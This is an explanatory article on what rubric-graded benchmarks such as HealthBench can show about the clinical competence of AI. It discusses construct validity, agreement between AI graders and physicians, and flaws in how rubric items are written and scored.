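# What Rubric-Graded Benchmarks Can and Cannot Show About the Clinical Competence of AI

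## What is a rubric-graded benchmark, and what would make it valid?

A benchmark for artificial intelligence (AI) is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed procedure for scoring the answers. A rubric-graded benchmark sets tasks that call for free text, such as a reply to a worried patient, and scores each answer against a rubric, which is a list of expert-written items, each worth positive or negative points. The format has become the leading way to assess large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) in medicine, as Farrow, Li and colleagues note in *When Rubrics Fail* (2026). Readers may take a high score to mean that a model is clinically competent. Whether the score supports that conclusion is a question of validity, which psychologists and examiners began studying several decades before AI researchers did.

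### Why medicine moved away from multiple choice

Until recently, most tests of medical AI were exams meant for humans. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the 100 most cited papers on medical language models from the preceding five years and found that 60% relied on public benchmarks built from medical exams. The most used was MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the United States Medical Licensing Examination. Such questions are appealing because each has one correct option, so a short program can mark thousands of answers without a doctor's help.

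A multiple-choice question lists the candidate diagnoses, which a patient does not. It also covers a single moment, whereas clinicians ask, test and revise over time. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, grant that multiple-choice benchmarks give an early signal, but one that reflects factual recall more than usefulness in practice. A single accuracy figure also hides the kinds of mistakes a model makes. Sun, Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, cite the Japanese national medical licensing examinations, where OpenAI's GPT-4 reached a passing score but language models sometimes chose options that doctors must strictly avoid. They ask the reader to imagine a practice hiring a junior doctor on excellent exam results alone. Few practices would do that, and medical students in the United Kingdom have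 to take a clinical and professional skills assessment as well as a knowledge test.

The company Synduct measured its clinical assistant at 95.4% on the US licensing examination, but its own staff doubted that they could tell from this score how the product would behave in complex cases. So they turned to HealthBench, a rubric-graded benchmark from OpenAI, as Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues explain in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (2025).

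Open answers are hard to mark. Older software counts the word sequences that an answer shares with a reference answer, so it gives a low score to a correct answer worded differently. Newer software compares meanings, but McKinney and colleagues warn that it can miss negations and numbers, which are crucial in a prescription. Clinicians who read every answer remain the gold standard, but they are slow and do not always agree. A second language model can also grade the answers, though Farrow and colleagues list studies in which such graders showed biases unrelated to clinical correctness.

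The rubric is a compromise between these methods. Physicians write weighted items once, and a language model can then apply them any number of times. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, attribute the appeal of rubrics largely to cost. They warn that even if a physician's authorship guarantees that an item is clinically correct, it does not guarantee that the item measures anything well.

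### How the marking works

Experts first read a conversation, decide what a good reply would contain and what a bad one might, and write each point down as a rubric item with a number of points. The AI system under test then writes its reply. An AI grader, which is another language model, reads the conversation, the reply and a rubric item, and marks the item met or not met. A program does the arithmetic. For conversation *i*, the score is

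$$s_i = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\,z_{ij}}{\sum_{j:\,w_{ij}>0} w_{ij}}$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the number of points attached to item *j*, and $z_{ij}$ is 1 if the grader marks the item met and 0 if not. The top line adds up every met item, penalties included. The bottom line adds up only the positive points on offer, so a score can never exceed 1 but can fall below 0. The word "met" needs some care with negative items, where it means that the reply contains the fault.

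In a hypothetical example of how the formula works, a person writes to a chatbot, "My chest feels tight and my left arm aches. What should I do?" The rubric has five items.

| Rubric item | Points |
|---|---|
| Urges emergency care | +10 |
| Lists warning signs | +4 |
| Asks about onset (when the pain began) | +4 |
| Uses plain language | +2 |
| Advises rest at home | −8 |

The positive criteria total 20 points. Suppose a reply explains in plain language which symptoms would be alarming and asks when the pain began, but never tells the person to get emergency care. It earns 4 + 4 + 2 = 10 points, or 50%. Now suppose another reply, written in dense medical jargon, urges emergency care and adds nothing else. It also scores 50%. Someone who sees only that score cannot tell whether the reply urged emergency care, and leaving out that advice could be fatal. If the plain-language reply also advised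 rest at home, it would lose 8 points but still score 2/20, or 10%.

A benchmark score is an average over many such conversations. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the official HealthBench procedure, which averages the conversation scores with equal weight, however many items each conversation has, and then clips the average to the range from 0 to 1. Ravichandran and colleagues give pseudocode that clips each reply's score instead. The choice can change the benchmark score. Suppose one reply is perfect (100%) and another only advises rest at home, in plain language (2 − 8 = −6 points, or −30%). Clipping only the average yields 35%, while clipping each reply first yields 50%, because the harmful reply then scores 0, the same as a useless one.

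### HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the benchmark that later analyses discuss most. It holds 5,000 conversations between a language model and a user, who may be a layperson or a health professional. The conversations range from a single message to several turns, and each ends with a user message that the model under test answers. Ravichandran and colleagues report that each conversation belongs to one of seven themes: emergency referrals, context-seeking, global health, health data tasks, communication suited to the user's expertise, responding under uncertainty, and depth of response. Each rubric item carries between −10 and +10 points and belongs to one of five axes: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality, and instruction following.

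HealthBench's rubrics come from a panel of 262 physicians. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a Chinese benchmark of similar design, reports that HealthBench has 48,562 rubric items, with a median of 11 per conversation. Farrow and colleagues count 49,184 items specific to one case and 8,053 shared ones. The shared items are drawn from a set of 34 that physicians agreed on and that recur across conversations, so the totals presumably differ depending on whether one counts repeats. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports a study that reused the rubrics to grade Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results. About 30% of the 41,180 items in that study described content to avoid.

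Ravichandran and colleagues reproduce a conversation in which a clinician writes that a haemophilia patient is still bleeding into a joint after treatment and that the blood pressure keeps dropping. The rubric awards 10 points for telling the user to call for help within the first sentence or two, 7 for mentioning fluid resuscitation and 8 for specific dosing of the clotting factor. It deducts 10 for failing to direct the user to emergency help. Synduct's assistant mentioned fluids, gave no dose and never told the clinician to call anyone. By the formula, its score is 7 − 10 = −3 points out of 25, or −12%. The physicians' rubric penalises the missing call twice, by withholding 10 points and deducting another 10. The chest-pain rubric above has no such deduction, so a response that doesn't mention emergency care can still score 50%.

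OpenAI's own GPT-4.1 serves as the AI grader. A later set, HealthBench Professional, applies the same approach to 525 conversations, with 1,135 items.

### Two things called "matching the experts"

The claim that an AI matches the experts' scoring can mean either that the AI is the candidate, and its answers satisfy the items experts wrote, or that it is the rater, and it gives someone else's answer the marks experts would have given. In the chest-pain case, the candidate succeeds by telling the person to call an ambulance, and the rater succeeds by noticing that a reply failed to do so.

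The rater's job is easier in one respect, since the rubric item already states what a good reply contains. Farrow and colleagues found evidence of this when three graders of differing capability scored pairs of correct and false medical answers. With a generic rubric, the graders differed widely in how well they separated correct answers from false ones. The gap narrowed as the rubrics became more specific, because the items supplied facts that a weaker grader lacked. So a model could mark chest-pain replies very competently from a detailed rubric and still give poor advice when writing its own.

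Evidence about a model as a rater should therefore be kept separate from evidence about it as a candidate. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 judgments in which physicians marked HealthBench's shared items met or not met. It cites a macro F1 of 0.709 for GPT-4.1 against such judgments, and notes that the model agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with one another. Macro F1 runs from 0 to 1 and balances missed cases against false alarms, averaged over the two labels. This result describes GPT-4.1 as a rater and doesn't show whether it would send someone who asked about a tight chest to hospital. The two roles are still connected, because the rater scores every candidate and its mistakes affect those scores.

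### What construct validity means

Nobody can observe clinical competence directly. Psychologists call such an ability a construct. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, define a construct as an attribute that a researcher postulates in people and assumes is reflected in their test performance. They distinguished construct validity from existing kinds of validation, which either compare a test with an outside measure of what the tester wants to know, taken at the same time or later, or check that the test fairly samples a defined body of material. Researchers need construct validity when no outside measure or body of content fully defines the quality they want to test. Clinical competence is surely such a quality, because patients of good doctors sometimes die and experts who rate doctors can be wrong.

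In their example, a test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough for anyone who only wants to predict sweaty palms. Saying that the test measures proneness to anxiety is an interpretation, and it needs more evidence because the test might measure academic ambition instead. If the test also correlates with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and with an established anxiety scale, and hardly at all with vocational aims, ambition becomes an unlikely explanation. Similarly, "this model's replies earned 60% of the available points" reports a result, while "this model is clinically competent" interprets it. That interpretation needs a theory and evidence against other explanations, for instance that the model writes long replies that mention everything.

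Forty years later, the psychologist Samuel Messick combined the older kinds of validity into one. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), he argued that validity is a property of the meaning people give a score and the actions they base on it, not of the test itself. He also held that validity is a matter of degree and includes the consequences of using the test. The joint standards of the American educational and psychological testing bodies took a similar view. Their definition, quoted in Shepard's *Evaluating test validity* (2016), ties validity to the interpretation of scores for a proposed use. On this view, calling a benchmark "validated" is incomplete without saying what it has been validated for.

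Messick named two main threats to validity, and both apply to rubrics. Construct underrepresentation means that the test leaves out part of the ability. In *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) criticize HealthBench as a measure of reasoning on these grounds, because it grades the quality of the answer, and a correct answer does not show that sound reasoning produced it. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores differ for reasons unrelated to the ability. Length is an obvious possible cause, since a reply that covers more ground tends to meet more items. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), HealthBench Professional adjusts its scores for response length. Irrelevant influences can also make a test too easy. Messick's example is a reading passage that some candidates already know well, and the equivalent for a language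 model is a benchmark conversation that has leaked into its training data.

Messick conceded that what counts as irrelevant is open to argument. The 2 points for plain language in the chest-pain rubric are relevant if the construct is the ability to advise patients, but irrelevant if it is the ability to recognise a heart attack. A benchmark's builders have to say which construct they mean before anyone can decide whether those points belong.

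A test that is valid for people may not be valid for AI. Alaa and colleagues observe that licensing exams work as proxies for human readiness after decades of refinement on human candidates, but they see no compelling reason to assume that the exams do the same for language models. A medical student who can list the warning signs of a heart attack would very probably also send a patient who had them to hospital, but whether a language model would do so has to be shown. When Alaa and colleagues checked popular exam benchmarks against real clinical data, they reported significant gaps. Sun and colleagues favour borrowing the methods of psychological testing, but they also caution that constructs developed for humans may not fully apply to AI. The problem affects rubric-graded benchmarks as well as multiple-choice ones.

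### Kane's four inferences

Messick's scheme lists kinds of evidence but gives little guidance on which to gather first. The measurement theorist Michael Kane addressed this by tracing the steps from a performance to a decision and identifying the assumptions made at each step. *Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016) explains his framework for people who assess health professionals. The framework's four inferences are scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. Each can fail while the others hold, as the chest-pain reply that scored 50% shows.

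Scoring turns the reply into a number, on the assumption that the number captures what matters about the reply. The grader must mark correctly, which can be difficult when, for example, it is unclear whether "see a doctor if it gets worse" counts as urging emergency care. The points must also be sensible. Someone had to decide that urging emergency care should be worth exactly as much as the other three positive items in this rubric combined. Finally, the items must anticipate the errors that occur. If the reply had recommended a dangerous dose of some drug, no item would have covered it and the score would have stayed at 50%. Farrow and colleagues give an example in which a safe answer and one with a hundredfold dose error received indistinguishable scores from the same rubric and grader.

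Generalisation extends the claim from this reply to everything the test is supposed to cover, such as other chest-pain messages and other emergencies. Examiners support it with a sampling plan, a large enough sample and evidence of consistent results. HealthBench's 5,000 conversations help a good deal, but McKinney and colleagues point out that a language model can give different outputs to the same input, so even an identical message sent again is a new observation. An average can also hide weaknesses, because a model that excels at summarising notes but fails at emergencies can have the same overall score as one that scores 50% on every theme.

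Extrapolation is the inference from performance on the test to performance in real life. Whoever wrote the chest-pain message chose its facts and mentioned the aching arm. A real person may leave the arm out or describe the tightness as indigestion. The rubric gives 4 points for asking when the pain began, but the marking ends with that reply, so nobody finds out what the model would have done with the answer. The score also doesn't show whether a frightened person would read as far as the important sentence and act on it. Cook and Hatala remark that examiners rarely care how well someone performs in a simulation for its own sake, and use it as a stand-in for real life. To support this inference, Cook and Hatala look for an authentic setting and for correlations with performance elsewhere, especially in real life.

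The decision inference assumes that the performance, even if real, justifies some action, such as offering the chatbot to the public. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to Kane's framework, treats a defensible decision as the purpose of all assessment. Cook and Hatala offer the blood test for prostate-specific antigen as a parallel. Its results are reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer, but doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening, because false alarms lead to needless biopsies and treating the cancers it finds often does not help the patient. It remains useful for monitoring cancer that has already been diagnosed. By analogy, a model that sent everyone with a twinge in the chest to hospital would earn its 10 points every time. Whether a health service should want that model depends on how many of those people have strained a muscle,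 and the rubric does not include that information.

A percentage score also has no built-in pass mark. Zheng and colleagues had physicians write answers to a sample of their Chinese cases and had other physicians mark them. On average, the answers met only 34% of the rubric items, probably because busy experts leave out much of what a rubric lists rather than because the doctors were incompetent. A score of 50% on such a benchmark therefore doesn't show that a model is a better clinician than they are.

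The central question about any rubric-graded benchmark is which of the four inferences a high score supports by itself. A high score alone does not support even the scoring inference, which involves only the answer and the marks, because a grader that marks too generously also produces high scores, and we cannot detect this from the scores alone.

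## If an AI grader agrees with physicians, what has been shown?

Benchmark builders check an AI grader by having physicians mark a sample of the same replies and comparing the two sets of marks. They usually report the result as a single figure, such as 83% agreement or a kappa of 0.59. These figures are easy to misread, partly because each statistic leaves out some information and the physicians who supply the reference marks often disagree with each other.

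### What the agreement figures measure

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two raters give the same mark. Raters sometimes agree by chance, and they do so more often when one mark is much more common than the other. Borgohain and Mariathas report that 77% of the marks in the physician judgments OpenAI released with HealthBench are "met". If two raters each marked items "met" at random 77% of the time, without reading the replies, both would choose "met" in 0.77 × 0.77 = 59.3% of cases and "not met" in 0.23 × 0.23 = 5.3%. They would therefore agree about 65% of the time.

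Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected from luck, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 0 when raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. HealthBench's physicians gave the same mark in 77.5% of cases, and chance alone would produce agreement in 64.6%. Kappa is therefore (0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646), or roughly 0.36, just over a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The calculation is approximate because it treats every case as having exactly two raters, which is true of 94.1% of them.

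Kappa can be close to zero even when two reviewers almost always agree, if nearly all their marks are the same. For *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to Japanese medicine and had two physicians review each of the reworked rubric items. The physicians gave the same verdict on 93.7% of the items, yet kappa was close to zero because they approved so many that chance alone would produce almost the same agreement. *The Stability Trap* (2026), which had language models check repeatedly whether instructions had been followed, found a similar pattern and calls the low values statistical artefacts. In the Japanese review, however, the low kappa also reflects a real failure to agree on faults. The two physicians jointly approved 93.6% of the items and gave the same adverse verdict on only about one in a thousand, so when one found a fault, the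 other hardly ever found the same one.

HealthBench itself uses macro F1. For a single label, F1 is twice the number of cases that both raters gave that label, divided by the total number of times the two raters used it. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so the rarer label counts as much as the common one. The table uses all three statistics to compare hypothetical graders with physicians who mark 77% of items met and split on 22.5% of cases.

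| Hypothetical grader | Raw agreement | Kappa | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always marks "met" | 77% | 0 | 0.44 |
| Marks "met" at random, 77% of the time | 65% | 0 | 0.50 |
| A second physician | 77.5% | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| Right when the physicians agree, "not met" when they split | 89% | 0.73 | 0.86 |

Raw agreement barely distinguishes a physician from a grader that marks every criterion as met. Macro F1 does distinguish them, but its baseline is 0.50, the score for random marking, rather than 0. It also doesn't show whether a grader is too lenient or too strict, because both kinds can get the same score.

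*MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, reports graders' agreement with physicians separately for "met" and "not met" marks. Its developers ran five candidate graders on 6,853 HealthBench cases that physicians had already marked. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b matched 84.0% of the physicians' "met" marks and 67.9% of their "not met" marks. GPT-5, a more capable model, matched 70.1% and 81.9%, respectively, and marked items met nearly 19 percentage points less often than the physicians did. The developers chose gpt-oss-120b because its overall share of "met" marks was closest to the physicians'. Someone worried mainly about graders overlooking omissions might have chosen GPT-5.

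Kappa and macro F1 suit yes-or-no marks. For ratings on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the answers rather than from the raters. A low ICC can mean that the raters are erratic or that the answers were all about equally good.

*MedHELM* (2025), a large collection of medical benchmarks, used the ICC to check a jury of several language models whose ratings are combined. The jury's ICC with clinicians was 0.47, against 0.43 between clinicians. This lead of 0.04 is weak evidence that the jury judges better than a clinician does, for two reasons. *MedHELM* first rescaled each rater's scores to the same average and spread, so a jury that gave every answer an extra point would have had the same ICC. It also compared the jury's average with the clinicians' average, whereas the 0.43 comes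 from pairs of individual clinicians. Averages are less noisy than single ratings, so the jury had the easier comparison.

### Where physicians disagree

The best evidence about the physicians themselves comes from Borgohain and Mariathas, who analysed all 60,896 of the HealthBench judgments. Using the 34 shared rubric items, 186 physicians marked 29,511 cases, where a case is one item applied to one reply in one conversation. The physicians who marked a case disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

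Borgohain and Mariathas first fitted a statistical model that divides the variation in the marks among its sources. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4%, so some physicians are stricter than others, but the average difference is small. Differences between rubric items accounted for 15.8%, because some items are easier to meet. Neither accounted for the remaining 81.8%. They call the 2.4% an ICC and compare it with MedHELM's 0.43, but the two figures aren't comparable. Their figure is the share of variation due to the raters, so lower is better, whereas higher is better for MedHELM's.

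The paper mostly treats the 81.8% as disagreement about particular cases. But its model has no term for the reply, so the 81.8% must also include variation that arises because some replies meet an item and others don't. The dispute rate gives a rough way to separate the two. If two marks on the same case differ 22.5% of the time, the variance within cases is half that rate, about 0.11, out of a total variance of 0.18. On this estimate, disagreement accounts for around three quarters of the 81.8%, and real differences between replies account for the rest. Disagreement is still the largest single source of variation, but its share is smaller than the 81.8% suggests.

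Most attempts to explain the disputes failed. The identity of the rubric item explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed, and HealthBench's labels for theme and axis explained almost none of the remainder. No medical specialty differed reliably from any other, and leaving out the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the dispute rate by only 0.06 percentage points. A model given a numerical summary of the full text of each case predicted disputes no better than chance. Items that call for a value judgment attracted more disputes than factual ones, but the effect was very small.

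One of the clearer patterns was that physicians agreed about replies that were plainly good or plainly bad and split over borderline ones. Part of this pattern comes from the method, because Borgohain and Mariathas measured a reply's quality by the same marks that show whether physicians disagreed. When they left the case in question out of the quality measure, the pattern remained but was weaker, explaining about 3% of the variation.

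Physicians also disagreed more often when a conversation lacked information. In a separate group exercise, physicians had labelled some conversations as uncertain for a reason that more information could fix, such as missing context or an ambiguous question, and others as uncertain because medicine has no settled answer. The physicians split on 28.0% of cases in the first group, compared with 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. The odds of a split (the chance of a split divided by the chance of no split) were 2.55 times as high. Where medicine had no settled answer, they split on 13.4% of cases, which is not detectably different from the rate with no uncertainty (an odds ratio of 1.01).

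This result is surprising because one would expect doctors to disagree most where medicine is least certain. Perhaps they can agree that a reply should admit uncertainty even when none of them knows the answer. But if someone reports a tight chest and gives no age or history, each physician has to guess the missing details, and they may well guess differently. Benchmark writers could therefore prevent some disagreements by supplying those facts, but probably not most, because the uncertainty labels explained only 3.4% of the variation.

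Nobody knows how much of the rest is plain inconsistency, because no physician in the HealthBench set marked the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas point to a study in which pathologists looked at the same breast biopsies twice. For the slides showing atypical cells, the pathologists repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

### How AI graders compare with physicians

GPT-4.1 scores a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians' marks, and *Does the Citation Matter?* reproduces this result, reporting 0.707 on a sample of 3,000 cases. Borgohain and Mariathas report that physicians marked against one another score between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the theme. They suggest reading the 0.709 as a limit set by the physicians' disagreements, since no grader can match both sides of a split. Disagreement does limit the score, but the last row of the table puts that limit at about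 0.86 or higher, based on HealthBench's overall rates. GPT-4.1 therefore seems to mark about as well as a second physician would, and still has room to improve.

Hisada and colleagues tested newer graders on 997 judgments from their Japanese version. Two physicians marked each reply independently, and a group that included physicians then settled the disagreements. Before that, the two physicians agreed on 75.6% of items, with a kappa of 0.51 and a macro F1 of 0.756. Nine AI grader configurations scored between 0.795 and 0.851 against the settled marks. All nine scored higher than the physicians, but the comparison has the same flaw as MedHELM's, because it measures the AI graders against marks whose disagreements had been resolved and each physician against the other's original marks.

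A grader can agree well with physicians on individual items and still differ from them considerably on the score of a single reply. In the study, even the best grader's score for a conversation differed from the physicians' by 14 percentage points on average. When it marked the same replies again against identical items, it changed 7.3% of its verdicts. Errors of that size matter a good deal when judging whether one particular answer was acceptable, but much less in an average over thousands of conversations, provided that they fall in both directions.

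*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies from across medicine that used language models as graders. In the 13 studies it compared on raw agreement with experts, agreement ranged from 0.66 to 0.96, with a median of 0.83. Kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.88 across 10 studies. One study that reported both measures found raw agreement of 0.80 but a kappa of 0.59. In another, the grader matched at least one expert 83% of the time but the majority of experts only 51% of the time. A developer advertising that grader could truthfully quote the 83% figure.

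Graders agree with experts most when the items are narrow. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), mostly at Google, built RubricsTree, a collection of more than 100 yes-or-no items for assessing health assistants that use data from wearable sensors. A language model selects the items that apply to each question. When compared with a panel of six experts who had not helped write the items, RubricsTree had an ICC of 0.876 and a kappa of 0.787, while an existing method that grades answers against broad principles had 0.291 and 0.431. Kappa was perfect for questions about the user's own health data but only 0.657 for explanations. The large gain is believable because two people are more likely to agree on whether a reply mentions a resting heart rate than on whether it is helpful. But breaking a judgment into small, checkable items would raise agreement even if the items left out something important.

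An overall agreement figure can also hide one very weak item. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), three language models voted on replies to users who showed signs of psychosis. The jury's overall kappa with the human consensus was 0.74, but kappa for individual items ranged from 0.34 to 0.97. It was very high for whether the reply failed to refer the user to help and lowest for whether the reply embellished what the user had said. Embellishing a delusion is arguably among the worst things a chatbot could do in that situation.

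Juries of models sometimes help. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) had ten models vote on whether clinical summaries contained particular facts. The jury's kappa with the majority of seven physicians was 0.81, higher than that of any model alone and higher than the 0.67 for a single physician, though the margins of error overlap. The gain depends on the members making different mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that juries added little when their members' judgments were highly correlated. Li and colleagues similarly warn that a grader from the same model family as the AI under test may share its gaps in knowledge, and so may miss exactly the errors that the AI makes.

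The largest recent audit covers general tasks rather than medicine. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 AI graders, which chose the better of two answers. On the benchmark MT-Bench, every grader's raw agreement with human judges exceeded its kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, and Jiang and colleagues repeat the figure as a warning to medical evaluators. But chance cannot explain the whole gap, because the best grader agreed with humans 84.9% of the time and had a kappa of only 0.511. With the one-in-three probability of chance agreement that Norman and colleagues give, 84.9% would correspond to a kappa of about 0.77. The raw figure excludes pairs that humans called a tie, which presumably accounts for much of the difference. Their advice to report kappa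 still holds, but the study does not justify subtracting 40 points from a medical grader's agreement rate.

The audit also found that a grader's rank depends on the test. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, ranked 5th of 21 on MT-Bench, which records human preferences, but near the bottom on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. Good agreement on one kind of judgment is therefore poor evidence of how well a grader will do on another.

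### Reliable marks and valid scores

Reliability is how consistent marks are across raters or occasions, while validity, as the first section explained, concerns what a score means. Norman and colleagues give a clear case of reliability without validity. They showed graders the same pairs of answers repeatedly and in both orders. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, was the most consistent grader they tested, with a reliability of 0.992 out of a maximum of 1. It was also the most biased by position, choosing the first answer at a rate 19 percentage points away from the 50% expected of a fair grader. A HealthBench grader sees one reply at a time, so it can't make this mistake, but it can make a different one just as consistently.

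Comparing an AI grader with physicians exposes errors that only the grader makes, but not biases that they share. Li and colleagues describe AI graders that reward fluent writing despite factual errors and treat an assertive tone as a sign of professional credibility. Physicians who mark quickly might do the same, which would raise the grader's agreement with them.

In Kane's terms, agreement supports only part of the scoring inference. It is evidence that the grader applies the items as physicians would, but not that the point values are sensible or the items are right. Hisada and colleagues describe a chest-pain conversation, originally in Brazilian Portuguese, for which the translated rubric still required Brazilian emergency numbers. None of 54 replies written for Japanese users earned the points for calling an ambulance, and a grader that withheld those points was following the rubric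 correctly. After physicians changed the number to the Japanese one, 48 of the replies earned them.

Even the evidence about how well the grader applies the items is limited, because the physicians in the HealthBench set marked only the 34 shared items. Most of a benchmark score comes from items written for a single conversation. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, these made up 85% of the items that GPT-4.1 graded (35,028 of 41,180). The 0.709 figure applies to them only if the grader handles them as well as it handles the shared ones. It may, since items specific to one conversation are often more concrete. The Japanese study is better evidence on this point because its physicians marked both kinds.

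The more serious limit is that the grader and the physicians both judge only what the rubric covers. The chest-pain rubric described earlier, for example, has no item on drug dose. A physician and an AI grader could give a reply with a dangerous dose identical marks on all five items, for a kappa of 1, without either making an error.

Farrow and colleagues found this pattern in real benchmarks. They inserted a single clinical error into each of many AI replies and compared the rubric scores before and after. When they marked 2,039 of these HealthBench pairs again with two other graders, the most common result for every grader was an unchanged score. They also asked 12 reviewers, including doctors and a pharmacist, whether the errors in a sample of the pairs could change the diagnosis or the treatment. The reviewers all agreed that wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds could, yet these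 were among the errors that the rubrics caught least often. The clinicians recognised the danger when asked about it, but if they had been marking the rubric items one by one, they would have had nowhere to record it.

Defenders of rubric grading can reasonably answer much of this by pointing out that a score has to be reliable before it can be valid. Under the usual assumptions of test theory, a score's correlation with any outside measure cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. A test with a reliability of 0.36 could correlate at most 0.6 with patients' outcomes, however well its items were chosen. So checking the grader against physicians is a necessary first step, and a benchmark that skipped it would deserve little trust.

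The variance analysis is also more encouraging for benchmarks than its totals alone suggest. Physicians differ very little in overall strictness, and their disagreements are scattered across individual cases. These disagreements largely cancel out in an average over 5,000 conversations, so a different panel of physicians would probably have produced a similar benchmark score.

AI graders differ more in strictness, and these differences do not cancel out. GPT-5's shortfall of 19 points in *MAM-AI* would lower the marks on a whole benchmark. Zheng and colleagues compared a strict GPT-5.1 grader with one they had aligned with physicians, and the strict grader marked fewer items as met for all 11 models. The same model came first under both graders, though the order below it changed somewhat. A comparison of models marked by the same grader is therefore better supported than a claim that a model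 satisfied 60% of what physicians asked for.

The defenders also argue that experts are the best reference available. For many rubric items this is surely right. Only judgment can settle whether a reply is clear enough for a frightened layperson, or whether "see a doctor if it gets worse" amounts to urging emergency care. When physicians disagree on such items, it makes sense to use more of them and have them discuss the hard cases, as the Japanese team did. But some of what people want to know about a medical answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the text. An electrocardiogram and blood tests will usually show whether the person with the tight chest was having a heart attack, and a panel of physicians who see only the conversation could unanimously get this wrong.

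## How does the way a rubric is written and added up shape the score?

Badly worded items, or points that don't reflect what matters to the patient, can make a score misleading even when physicians and an AI grader agree on every mark. Dixit and Hosseini observe that evaluators put nearly all their effort into measuring models and very little into checking rubrics. In September 2026 they tested whether the wording of rubric items changes scores on three medical benchmarks: HealthBench Professional, LiveMedBench and MentalHealthBench.

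### Eight kinds of flaw

They started from RIFT, a general list of eight rubric flaws that other researchers had published earlier that year. Four flaws apply to single items and four to a whole rubric. The examples in the table are invented, and all concern the person with the tight chest.

| Flaw | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | A vague term with nothing to anchor it | "Is suitably reassuring" |
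| Non-atomic (bundled) | Several requirements in one item | "Urges emergency care and lists warning signs" |
| Ungrounded | A factual check without the facts | "Gives the correct survival rate" |
| Misaligned or rigid | The wrong aim, or a needlessly narrow demand | "Uses the term 'myocardial infarction'" |
| Missing items | No item for something the message calls for | Nothing about whether to drive to hospital |
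| Hackable | Points available without a better reply | One point for every warning sign named |
| Low-signal | Similar scores for replies of very different quality | 50% with or without emergency advice |
| Redundant | The same behaviour counted twice | +10 for urging emergency care, −10 for not urging it |

Dixit and Hosseini used the language model GPT-5.4 to check HealthBench Professional for these flaws. It flagged 65.4% of the items as misaligned or rigid, 40.7% as subjective, 29.6% as bundled and 23.3% as ungrounded. It also flagged 97.7% of the rubrics as incomplete and 89.7% as containing low-signal items.

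Other models gave very different figures. Across five models used to detect flaws, the share of rubrics flagged as hackable ranged from 1.6% to 41.9%, and the share flagged as low-signal from 12.4% to 89.7%. The models agreed little on which rubrics were flawed, with an average kappa between pairs of 0.08 to 0.30, depending on the flaw. They agreed much more on whether a reply met a rubric item, with kappas between 0.74 and 0.88.

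A majority vote of the five detectors gave lower rates: 55.9% misaligned or rigid, 20.6% ungrounded, 16.4% subjective and 11.3% bundled. These rates are still weak evidence, because the detectors barely agreed with each other and no clinician checked the labels. The finding that 89.1% of the rubrics lack a needed item is the most plausible, because HealthBench Professional has only about two rubric items per conversation.

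The detectors may also miss flaws. In MentalHealthBench, 12% of the items contain "at least one of" or "all of", phrases that explicitly mark a bundle, but two detectors each flagged only about 6% of those items as bundled. They may have missed the rest or treated the bundling as harmless.

### Splitting items and marking again

Testing whether bundling does any harm doesn't require a detector. Dixit and Hosseini used those fixed phrases to find the bundled items in HealthBench Professional. They replaced each bundled item, worth *P* points and containing *N* parts, with *N* separate items worth *P/N* points each. They kept the replies and all other items unchanged and had the same AI grader mark everything again. After the split, a reply that meets *k* of the parts earns *kP/N* points.

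| Wording | Before the split | After the split |
|---|---|---|
| "At least one of" | $P$ if $k \geq 1$, otherwise 0 | $kP/N$ |
| "All of" | $P$ if $k = N$, otherwise 0 | $kP/N$ |

Suppose the chest-pain rubric gives 4 points for mentioning at least one of four named warning signs. A reply that mentions only breathlessness earns all 4 points, but it would earn 1 if the item were split into four 1-point items. If the rubric instead requires all four signs, a reply that mentions three earns nothing, but it would earn 3 after the split. So splitting should lower scores on "at least one of" items and raise them on "all of" items. The effects are reversed for penalties.

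These opposite predictions rule out the simpler explanation that the grader was merely stricter the second time, because that would have lowered scores for both kinds of item.

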